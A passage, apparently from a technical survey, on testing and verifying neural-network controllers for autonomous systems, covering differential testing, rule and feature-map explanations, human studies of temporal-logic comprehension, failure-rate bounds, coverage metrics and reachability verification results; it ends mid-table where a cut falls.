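Rules can also describe how a new version of a controller differs from the old one. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the original InterFuser, a neural driving system, with a version they had retrained on additional data.

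The tool CoCoMagic runs each version in a simulated scene and again after a change to the scene. For example, if the change adds a pedestrian in front of the car or turns sunshine into rain, the car should slow down. The tool measures how far each version falls short of this and searches for scenes where the two versions differ most. In one scene with a pedestrian and rain, the original version stopped, while the retrained one passed close to the pedestrian without slowing down enough.

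Chance can also produce apparent differences, because the simulator doesn't always give the same result. When the team repeated 412 tests with an apparent difference, 53 fell below the threshold or were invalid. The team could also keep the scenes realistic by starting the search from about 800 recorded driving scenes and penalising tests that moved far from them. This brought the tests 47 per cent closer to the recorded scenes, but the search found 34 per cent fewer distinct differences, and these were milder on average.

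The team used RuleFit to summarise 2,573 tests, including 606 in which the versions did not differ. RuleFit trains many decision trees and turns their branches into rules. It then predicts the difference between the versions as a weighted sum of rules and input features, with most weights set to zero. The team allowed at most 30 rules, partly because people can take in only a limited number. The table compares RuleFit with two methods that keep all their trees.

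| Method | Average error | Rules or branches | Conditions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.71 | 29 | 2.1 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 1,010 | 3.9 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.67 | 2,010 | 4.1 |

RuleFit produces a much shorter list of rules and loses little accuracy. However, all three methods are rough, given that the differences CoCoMagic found averaged only about 1.55, even excluding the smallest. The team also reports that the rules covered every test with a difference, but this is weak evidence that they explain the differences, because a single rule that applied to every test would do the same.

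One rule links worse behaviour in the new version to driving slowly with a pedestrian very close on the left, and another links better behaviour to driving slowly in the dark. The team describes such rules as starting points for further investigation, not diagnoses.

Four professionals with two to nine years of experience in autonomous driving rated the ten most important rules on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.0 for how easy the rules were to understand and 3.8 for how much they helped to decide what to test next. Of the 40 ratings for ease, 31 were "easy" or "very easy".

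These answers are encouraging, but four people are too few to show how engineers in general would respond. If only half of all engineers found such rules easy, all four people in a random group would still find them easy about one time in 16. The 40 ratings don't solve this problem, because each person gave ten of them.

The team had also translated RuleFit's output into ordinary language before the professionals saw it, so a condition on the sine of a pedestrian's heading became a pedestrian "moving toward the right". Each rule came with a video example. The ratings therefore apply to the rules, the translation and the videos together. Nobody checked whether the professionals had understood the rules correctly, such as by asking them to predict which version would do worse in a new scene.

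### Feature maps

A feature map arranges tests in a grid. Each axis is a feature of the test, such as the number of turns in a road, and each cell contains tests with similar values. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes several tools that build such maps.

DeepHyperion takes a test from the map, changes it slightly, runs the changed test and finds the cell where it belongs. If that cell already contains a test, the tool keeps the one closer to failing. This spreads the search over the whole map instead of collecting hundreds of similar failures in one corner. Repeated searches show what share of the tests in each cell failed.

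People have to choose the axes. For the roads, four people looked at pictures and rated the features they noticed on a five-point scale. They compared their ratings on 40 roads, then divided another 400 among themselves. Next, they looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The number of turns, for example, correlated with how complex a road looked, at 0.63. The same process for handwritten digits produced a feature called "smoothness", but the raters agreed on only 66 per cent of the images and no formula matched their ratings, so DeepHyperion doesn't use it.

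### Maps of a steering network

Zohdinasab tested an improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, on a network that steers a simulated car using camera images. In ten hours of simulated driving, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than ten map cells on average for each of three pairs of features. In one example map, the network had trouble on roads with sharp curves, whether or not the roads were complex in other ways. An engineer could respond, for instance, by adding sharp curves to the training data.

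The three pairs in the main experiment are less helpful, because each includes at least one measure of how the car drove. Two use the car's average distance from the centre of the lane. The car fails when it leaves its lane, so this measure partly describes the failure instead of explaining it.

Another of Zohdinasab's tools, DeepAtash-LR, lets an engineer choose a cell and generates failures there. On average, it found 3.6 failures in the chosen cell, compared with 0.06 for DeepHyperion-CS. Zohdinasab then retrained the network on some of the failing roads and tested it on the rest. The retrained network completed 57 to 75 per cent of the roads it was tested on, depending on the features, although it had failed on all of them before. Its success rate on ten ordinary roads stayed between 93 and 100 per cent.

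This result suggests that many failures with similar features share a weakness. But extra training on any difficult roads might also have helped, and the experiment didn't test that.

### Features found by a program

DeepTheia, also from Zohdinasab's thesis, finds features without needing people to name them. It feeds each image into a neural network, either the one under test or a separate one, and takes the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these numbers vary most, which become the axes of the map. DeepTheia can also use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to change the test images.

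Zohdinasab tested DeepTheia only on image classifiers. On handwritten digits, its features separated failing from passing inputs better than features people had chosen. It also worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for which people had not been able to define suitable features. Human assessors found that the images in a cell formed a coherent group, which suggests that people can see what those images have in common. A steering network would be a harder case because its failures depend on a whole drive, not a single image.

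Zohdinasab also compared feature maps with two methods that highlight parts of the input. Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels or words by how much they contributed to the classifier's answer. LIME changes parts of the input and measures how the answer changes. For the same failures, these methods and the feature maps gave quite different explanations, so Zohdinasab recommends using both kinds.

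In 48 questionnaires about two classification tasks, people found none of the explanations useful in 28 per cent of cases. The comparison didn't include steering networks, so we don't know how engineers would judge the road maps.

### Named or discovered features?

An engineer can understand a feature such as "many turns" without help, but choosing features takes work, and a map of them can't show a problem that depends on something nobody thought to measure. If low sun makes the steering network err, a map of turns and curvature will have passes and failures in the same cells without showing why.

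A program can pick up patterns that nobody has named, but its axes are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the images in a cell and guess what they share, just as people had to translate STARLA's abstract states before they could use its rules. They may guess wrong, especially if the images share several properties. DeepTheia's axes also depend on what the network under test represents. If the network ignores a detail that matters for safety, its layers may not separate images by that detail.

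The router example suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Engineers can supply meaningful quantities and let the program search for combinations and limits that they wouldn't have guessed. If some cells still contain both passes and failures, they can sort those tests further using features found by a program. Once they have guessed what the failing tests share, such as low sun, they can vary only that property in new tests to check whether the failures depend on it.

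## How well do people judge requirements and test results?

Most of the methods so far depend on people to check that the formula expresses what the designer wants and to decide whether a run that violates it is a failure worth fixing. A few experiments have measured how well people make these judgements.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 adults to judge STL formulas for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it brings a flag home without running into any of the red robots, which never move. In each trial, participants saw a starting position and a formula, and had to say whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins the game. They could answer "yes", "no, because no plan can satisfy it" or "no, because some plans that satisfy it lose".

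In a made-up example, a formula requires blue to be at the flag at some point within 30 steps, and to be at home at some point within 30 steps. The formula looks right, but blue can satisfy it without winning. If blue starts at home, the second requirement is met at step 0, so blue can walk to the flag and stay there.

Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the team also invited researchers in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods. Everyone first learned the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

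On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the formulas were valid, so answering "yes" every time would have given about 50 per cent.

The team presented the formulas as raw formulas, as indented text with English words in place of the symbols, and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Complexity had no significant effect either, though participants tended to make slightly more errors on more complex formulas. The longest formula had only 49 symbols, and most real robots would need longer ones, so the experiment doesn't show that length is harmless.

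### Why people accept bad formulas

Most of the participants' judgments were correct when a formula was valid but wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to accept formulas an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan, although a formula is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. The bias is dangerous in safety work because it leads people to approve formulas that allow failures.

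Participants were also almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Those who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28). This group was very confident, and its confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust a formula, although with only 13 people in the group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

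Researchers often assume that people can understand formal requirements. Siu and colleagues looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this about temporal logic, the family of logics that includes STL, and found 25. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people. The claim that NExG improves explainability hasn't been tested on people either.

### Does it help to work through examples?

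Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. In their simpler game, a robot has to reach a target within 30 steps and never come within one space of a stationary opponent. The 55 participants each judged ten formulas as valid or invalid, so random guessing would give 50 per cent.

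Some participants only gave an answer, while others first had to draw runs on the grid. An answer of "valid" required three runs that satisfied the formula and won, and "invalid" required one that satisfied the formula and lost. For some of the participants who drew runs, a program also checked whether each run satisfied the formula. The accuracy and time figures exclude people who gave up, and the table leaves out four participants who did the task while thinking aloud.

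| Task | Correct answers | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Draw runs first | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Draw runs first, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

Drawing runs nearly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. With around 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five or even ten points. Scores were higher than in 2023, but there were only two possible answers this time, so the increase doesn't show progress.

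The drawings suggest why the exercise didn't help more. Without the program's check, 34 per cent of the runs people drew didn't satisfy the formula. People who understood the formula could also reach the wrong verdict. When a formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied it. The people who gave these wrong answers had found winning runs but missed the losing one. The task may have encouraged this by accepting three winning runs as enough support for "valid".

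One participant used a better strategy, saying "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." This is essentially falsification by hand. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could help by showing people runs that only just satisfy the formula. In the game, a program could find the losing runs itself, because the rules for winning are precise. In practice, the intention exists only in the designer's head, so a person still has to judge the runs.

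### Reading formulas, writing them and matching them to runs

Other experiments have tested the skills involved separately, using linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is related to STL but treats time as a series of steps and uses statements that are either true or false, such as "the red light is on". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. The study began after a research talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later tested symposium attendees, and some people who were probably their colleagues, on a version of LTL for runs that end.

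The table shows the share of wrong answers. For the first three groups, the figures for matching include only answers in which the team identified a misconception, so the true error rates may be slightly higher. The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between tasks are more reliable than comparisons between groups.

| Group | Does this run satisfy this formula? | Put a formula into English | Write a formula from English |
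|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 8% | 20% | 34% |

Every group, including specialists, made the most errors when writing formulas. The most common mistake in the 2022 paper was leaving out "always", so that the formula constrained one moment instead of the whole run. People also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but about half of the students in 2021 thought red could also stay on forever.

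People were much better at deciding whether a single run satisfies a formula. This probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of the STL experiments, where participants had to consider every run that the formula allows. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed the matching answers from the 2022 paper and found signs of the same bias. People had more trouble recognising that a run violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

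### A partly contrary result

No one seems to have directly replicated either STL experiment yet, but a more recent paper is more encouraging. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for exploring how a trained controller behaves. The user picks conditions from drop-down menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". The tool turns them into a temporal-logic formula and shows video clips of runs that satisfy it.

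After about ten minutes of training, 38 people without a background in logic answered six questions by matching queries with clips or descriptions. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On four of the questions, about 90 per cent of the answers were correct.

This was an easier task than validation because the menus allowed only a start, an end and a constraint on what happens in between, and nobody had to work out everything a formula permits. The errors also fit the earlier findings. About 90 per cent of them came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the constraint, which people often ignored. The constraint is the part of the query that most requires reasoning about time, since the start and end each describe a single moment.

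Amitai and colleagues also tested whether the tool helps people find a fault. They built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find out what triggered the change. Four of the eight who used the tool identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched clips chosen by another program.

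Six of the eight students with the tool revised their first hypothesis after looking at more runs, and four of those six got closer to the right answer. Only one student in the other group revised a hypothesis, and her answer got worse. The groups were too small to prove that the tool is better, and the students with the tool had started with weaker hypotheses, which gave them more room to improve.

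### Judging a simulated drive

People may disagree with a test result even when the formula behind it is correct. Tests of self-driving software often use a simple test oracle that fails a car if it leaves its lane, so a car can drive through a red light and still pass. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with the judgement of 50 people, most of them recruited from academic computer science.

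The participants watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. In each simulator, they saw the car from outside on an ordinary screen, from outside in virtual reality, and from the driver's seat in virtual reality. For each view, they had a practice drive and rated the safety of two other drives, one without obstacles and one with obstacles, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In CARLA, they then rated further drives in which they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, but not its steering. They also rated how realistic the tests in each simulator were.

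People broadly agreed with the rule, rating drives that passed as safer than drives that failed, but their judgments differed from it when the tests became more complex. Obstacles had no significant effect on the ratings when the car stayed in its lane, but when it left its lane, people rated the drive as much less safe if there were obstacles. The rule fails the car for leaving its lane whether or not there are obstacles, so it can't distinguish a harmless excursion from one that ends in a collision. One participant thought the car drove well even though it left the road at the end, because it didn't hit anything. Others complained that the car ignored stop signs or drove too close to other vehicles, neither of which the rule checks.

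An engineer could bring the oracle closer to these judgements by adding requirements for collisions, distances and traffic signals. But people's ratings also depended on things a formula would normally leave out. Participants felt significantly safer when they could control the speed. Birchler and colleagues suggest that people may distrust the software that drives the car, but these drives always came after the others in CARLA, so participants may have felt safer because they had become used to the simulator. A person who slows down before an obstacle may also make the drive safer in reality. When a person controls the speed, they are part of the closed loop, so the ratings no longer apply to the controller alone.

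Obstacles lowered the ratings whether or not participants controlled the speed. Virtual reality made little difference compared with an ordinary screen. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the tests 17 per cent more realistic than older participants did. The sample was small and not representative, so this age difference may not hold for people in general, but it suggests that a panel's ratings can depend on who is on it.

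When participants explained their realism ratings, they commented most often on how the objects and surroundings looked (32 positive comments and 14 negative). Comments on the placement, scale and number of objects were more often negative (14) than positive (11). These comments matter more for test generation, because better graphics can't fix an obstacle in an unrealistic place.

A realistic scene can still be an invalid test. In Jodat and colleagues' autopilot example, an aircraft has to climb with its nose pointing down, which is impossible but might look convincing on a screen. Birchler and colleagues asked about realism once per simulator, so their results don't show how often people would reject an individual test as invalid.

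### What do these results say about professional designers?

The STL experiments are strong evidence that not everyone can check a requirement once it is written in formal logic. They are much weaker evidence of how often professional designers would make mistakes, and Siu and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about that.

Professionals know their own system, can take hours over a formula instead of a minute or two, and can run simulations to see what it allows. They also stand to lose more than 67 cents if they answer wrongly. But their formulas are often longer than the ones in the experiments, and they may have written the formulas themselves, which could make errors harder to see. Half of the formulas in the 2023 experiment were invalid. Designers who expect nearly all of their formulas to be right may be even more inclined to accept a bad one.

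Few of the participants resembled professionals. In the 2024 experiment, only seven people rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. The LTL studies included more specialists, who still made many errors when writing formulas, but they worked without their usual tools, and those who finished on the spot at the symposium had only 15 minutes. Siu and colleagues also discuss research from the 1990s in which computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language, sometimes relied on everyday reasoning instead of logic. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training did. Short courses helped people read formulas but not interpret them correctly.

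The training in the STL experiments was brief, so we can't infer from the results what months of practice would achieve. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor that adapts its exercises to each learner's misconceptions. This could reduce errors such as a missing "always". But finding the exception to a rule may be a separate skill, and Siu and colleagues suggest learning from how auditors and quality inspectors train.

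The results also suggest giving less weight to designers' own opinions. Four driving professionals said that most of the RuleFit rules they rated were easy to understand, but the formal-methods experts in the 2023 experiment were confident even when they were wrong. A better test would insert errors into some of the requirements for a system that engineers know, then count how many errors they find with their normal tools.

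### Can a program use a formula that people misread?

A defender of formal requirements could accept all of these results and still argue that the formula is meant for the program to use. A search needs a precise requirement to calculate robustness, and the calculation is correct whether or not anyone understands the formula. The formula also produces the same result for the same test, regardless of who is watching or whether they are wearing a headset.

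This is a good defence of using formulas in a search, but the result still applies only to the formula as written. Similarly, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that when a robot plans from translated instructions, its plan is correct only relative to the translation.

A formula that is too loose is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it may leave the designer no suspicious run to examine. If the formula is too strict, testing can produce a counterexample that the designer considers acceptable, which may reveal the mistake.

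Suppose the intended requirement is "whenever the temperature is above 100 degrees, the valve is open", and the engineer leaves out "always". The formula then applies only to the first moment of the run. If every run starts at 20 degrees, the temperature is 80 degrees below the threshold at that moment, so the robustness is at least 80 whatever happens later. The controller could keep the valve shut at 300 degrees, and the search would still report a robustness of at least 80. An engineer might notice that the robustness hardly changes between runs, but only by looking at the numbers. This problem is realistic because a missing "always" was the most common error when people wrote LTL formulas.

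People can check a formula by looking at runs instead of reading it. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes this kind of check on formulas that a program generated from a driving code. For each formula, the program produced a shortest possible run that violated it, and two of the researchers judged whether that run also broke the written rule. If it didn't, the formula was wrong. This check can reveal a formula that is too strict, but it would not expose the missing "always", because a run that starts above 100 degrees with the valve shut violates both the formula and the intended requirement.

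To find that mistake, the engineer has to see a run that the formula accepts even though the temperature later rises above 100 and the valve stays shut. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing runs that only just satisfy the formula, but that might not be enough, because this run satisfies it by a large margin. A tool that shows varied examples of accepted runs would have a better chance. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one such tool, STL Debugger, which lets users write a formula, use examples to see what it means, and revise it. The researchers found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but this was their own experience, not the result of an experiment.

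A program could also choose the examples by comparing possible formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the program starts with a large set of candidate formulas, sometimes millions, and gives a person runs to label as acceptable or unacceptable, so the person never has to read or write a formula. Each label rules out every candidate inconsistent with it. In the valve example, labeling the run with the hot, closed valve as unacceptable eliminates the formula without "always".

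This approach relies on people's judgement of single runs, which the LTL experiments suggest is much better than their ability to write formulas. But participants in those experiments judged whether a run satisfied a given formula, not whether the run was acceptable, and a study of the labelling method with human users is still to come. A wrong label could also eliminate the correct formula. For tests like Birchler and colleagues' simulated drives, the labels might depend on whether the person was watching the car or controlling its speed.

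## What can be concluded when no failure is found?

If a search finds no counterexample to a formula that people agree is right, the controller may be safe, or the search may have missed a failure. To learn more, an engineer can estimate how often the controller fails, measure how much of its behaviour the tests exercised, or try to prove that it meets the requirement.

### A failure rate from clean runs

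If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A controller that failed more often than once in 1,000 runs would complete 3,000 runs without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent (4.7/n, where n is the number of runs).

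The bound doesn't rule out failures. When Bak and Tran simulated aircraft that started at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 0.07 collisions on average, so about 93 per cent of batches should contain none. A batch with no collisions gives a bound of two collisions per million encounters. This bound is correct but more than 40 times the true rate, and an engineer who ran only that batch still wouldn't know that collisions can happen.

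The failure rate also applies only to a run of the tested length. If a run covers 200 metres of taxiing and the aircraft taxis 10 kilometres in a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent per run means about a 5 per cent chance of failure per day.

### When the bound doesn't apply

The formula requires independent runs drawn from the conditions of use. An adaptive search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so its runs may all be small variations of the same case. On the steam condenser from the ARCH-COMP competition, random sampling and ForeSee each found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations. The 15,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.02 per cent for random sampling, but they give no bound for ForeSee because its runs are not independent.

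Even the valid bound covers only input signals drawn in the same way as those tested. Violations are rare among random signals, but FReaK, which learns how the condenser responds, finds them easily. An engineer who expects unusual or hostile inputs therefore can't rely on the 0.02 per cent figure.

If an engineer retrains a controller on the failures from a set of 3,000 tests and then reruns the same tests, finding no failures is weak evidence that the controller will work in new situations. For stronger evidence, the engineer has to freeze the retrained controller's weights and test it on new random runs.

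The sampled conditions may also differ from real ones. Suppose only 30 of 3,000 clean drives took place at night. For night driving alone, the bound is about 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of real driving is at night, the overall failure rate could be about 3 per cent, 30 times the bound the engineer would have reported. More runs don't correct an inaccurate simulator. A million clean runs in a simulator that overestimates tyre grip give a bound of 0.0003 per cent, but that bound applies only to cars with as much grip as the simulated ones.

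### Coverage of neurons and states

Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have exercised. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which treats neurons like the lines of a program. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. One test produces outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and another produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. The first three neurons each exceed 0.5 in at least one test, so coverage is 75 per cent.

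The share of neurons covered depends on the network as well as the tests. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network and 83.6 per cent in another.

For a controller, a tester can measure coverage of the plant's states instead. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which presents the fuzzer CureFuzz, divides the range of each state variable into 5, 10 or 100 bins and counts the share of the resulting cells that tests visit. Cart-Pole has four state variables, so ten bins give 10,000 cells and 100 bins give 100 million. A run of 3,000 episodes with 200 steps each can visit at most 600,000 cells, which could cover every cell with ten bins but at most 0.6 per cent of them with 100. Some cells may also be impossible to reach, a difficulty that NExG's coverage test shared.

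*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. Counting neurons or cells meets all three conditions, but Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how much the neurons' outputs vary, does not. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tests now exercise more behaviour.

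Neural Coverage deals with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score. As a result, the same four tests score 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Does higher coverage go with more faults?

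Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies up to May 2025 and conclude that higher structural coverage doesn't necessarily help detect errors. In one of these studies, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. The high-coverage tests found errors largely because the programs that generated them were designed to fool the network.

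Surprise coverage is a partial exception. It measures how far a test's neuron outputs are from those seen in training, divides these distances into equal ranges and counts how many the tests cover. Guo and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which it indicated errors better than neuron coverage did. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) included two versions of surprise coverage among its measures and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

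Most of these results come from image classifiers. Of the 89 papers in Guo and colleagues' survey, 64 used the same collection of handwritten digits. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) provides more direct evidence about controllers. The fuzzer MDPFuzz favours tests whose results are unlike earlier ones. In most cases, it found more faults with this guidance switched off, contrary to the original paper's conclusion.

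More encouragingly, Guo and colleagues also found that sequences covering more of the state space tended to earn lower rewards for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that those sequences included harder situations, but a low reward is not the same as a failure, as the Cart-Pole example showed.

A coverage figure is therefore most useful when it is low. If no test has visited states where the pole leans left while the cart moves quickly to the right, the tester knows what to try next. Even when the tests have visited every cell, each cell may still contain failing states that they missed.

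### Reachability analysis

Random runs and coverage provide evidence about a finite number of runs. Reachability analysis can cover every run from an infinite set of starting states. It encloses the reachable set in a simple shape, such as a box, and works as follows:

1. Enclose all allowed starting states.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's output for every state in the enclosure.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that the system can reach before the network acts again, for any output within those bounds.
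4. Check whether this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the required period.

If the enclosures never overlap the unsafe set, no run from the starting set can enter the unsafe set. An overlap doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because the enclosures usually include states that the system can't reach.

A small example shows how these extra states accumulate. Let the plant be xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u, and let the network have two ReLU neurons:

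u = −0.5 × max(0, x) + 0.5 × max(0, −x).

The control input u equals −0.5x, so the true state x halves at every step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. Simple interval arithmetic gives each neuron an output between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the ranges of x and u gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state.

| Step | True range | Calculated range |
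|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 |

After two steps, the calculated range overlaps the unsafe set, although the real system is moving towards zero. The calculation combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the network outputs −0.5 when x is 1.

Splitting the starting range reduces the error. With two equal pieces, the range after the first step is ±1, and with four it is ±0.75. The computation soon becomes large, because cutting each of 12 state variables into four pieces gives almost 17 million boxes. Better tools also track how the output depends on the state. In this example, substituting u = −0.5x before adding gives exactly 0.5x. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in the competition, does something similar by bounding the network's output with linear functions of the state.

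### The 2026 competition results

The ARCH-COMP category for neural-network control systems had four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, which gives 23 cases. The table combines the results that Sasaki and colleagues report. A case counts as verified if at least one tool proved it for the full starting set.

| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
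|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | Verified |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3, plus the last advisory | 3 verified, 5 falsified |
| Cart with a rotating weight (3 cases) | 4 | Verified |
| Unicycle | 4 | Verified |
| Double pendulum (2 cases) | 4 | 1 verified, 1 falsified |
| Robot navigation (2 cases) | 4 | Verified |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown |
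| Cruise control | 6 | Verified |
| Attitude control | 6 | Verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Verified |
| Airplane | 12 | Falsified |

The tools settled 21 of the 23 cases, but the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The results hardly changed from the previous year, except that the tool JuliaReach ran faster. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also gives results for a fifth tool, NNV, which had to split the single pendulum's starting set into 1,400 regions to prove the requirement.

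The number of state variables doesn't determine how hard a case is to verify. Cart-Pole has only four state variables, but its network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved the requirement only after the starting range of each variable was reduced to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. For spacecraft docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. This requirement is nonlinear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squared state variables.

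The tools also differ a lot on the same case. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach verified it only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. CORA verified the navigation controller trained on sets of states in 2.3 seconds, but needed almost seven minutes for the other, which had standard training on single states.

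Some verdicts depend on easily overlooked details. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, a pilot can follow an advisory with different accelerations, but the tools assumed a fixed rule for choosing one. When the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst.

Three tools verified the single pendulum, but the tool immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because they describe different closed loops. Immrax assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously, while in the benchmarks it acts only at fixed intervals.

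### Proofs about controllers that use images

A proof needs a set of possible inputs. Engineers can easily write down a range of positions and headings, but not the set of all pictures that look like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a network to generate the pictures, and applies this approach to the taxiing controller that Julian and colleagues had attacked with small disturbances.

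The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a painted dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, then connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which makes verification practical:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
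2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture can produce.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edge as unsafe, then keep marking any cell that can lead to a marked one.

The aircraft can't leave the runway from an unmarked cell. The unmarked cells covered every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway were near its edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. A forward analysis also showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

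The proof assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera takes. All the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed pictures near the limits.

The distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator can produce measures how much the generator misses. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The share of training pictures within a chosen distance of a generated picture shows which of two generators is better, but not whether the controller is safe on the pictures in between.

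Those small differences can matter. Julian and colleagues drove the aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32, which is less than the distance produced by turning one black pixel white. The proof doesn't cover disturbed pictures, so it doesn't contradict this failure.

### What an engineer gets from each result

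| Result | What it provides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | A run to replay, explain and repair | The requirement and the simulator |
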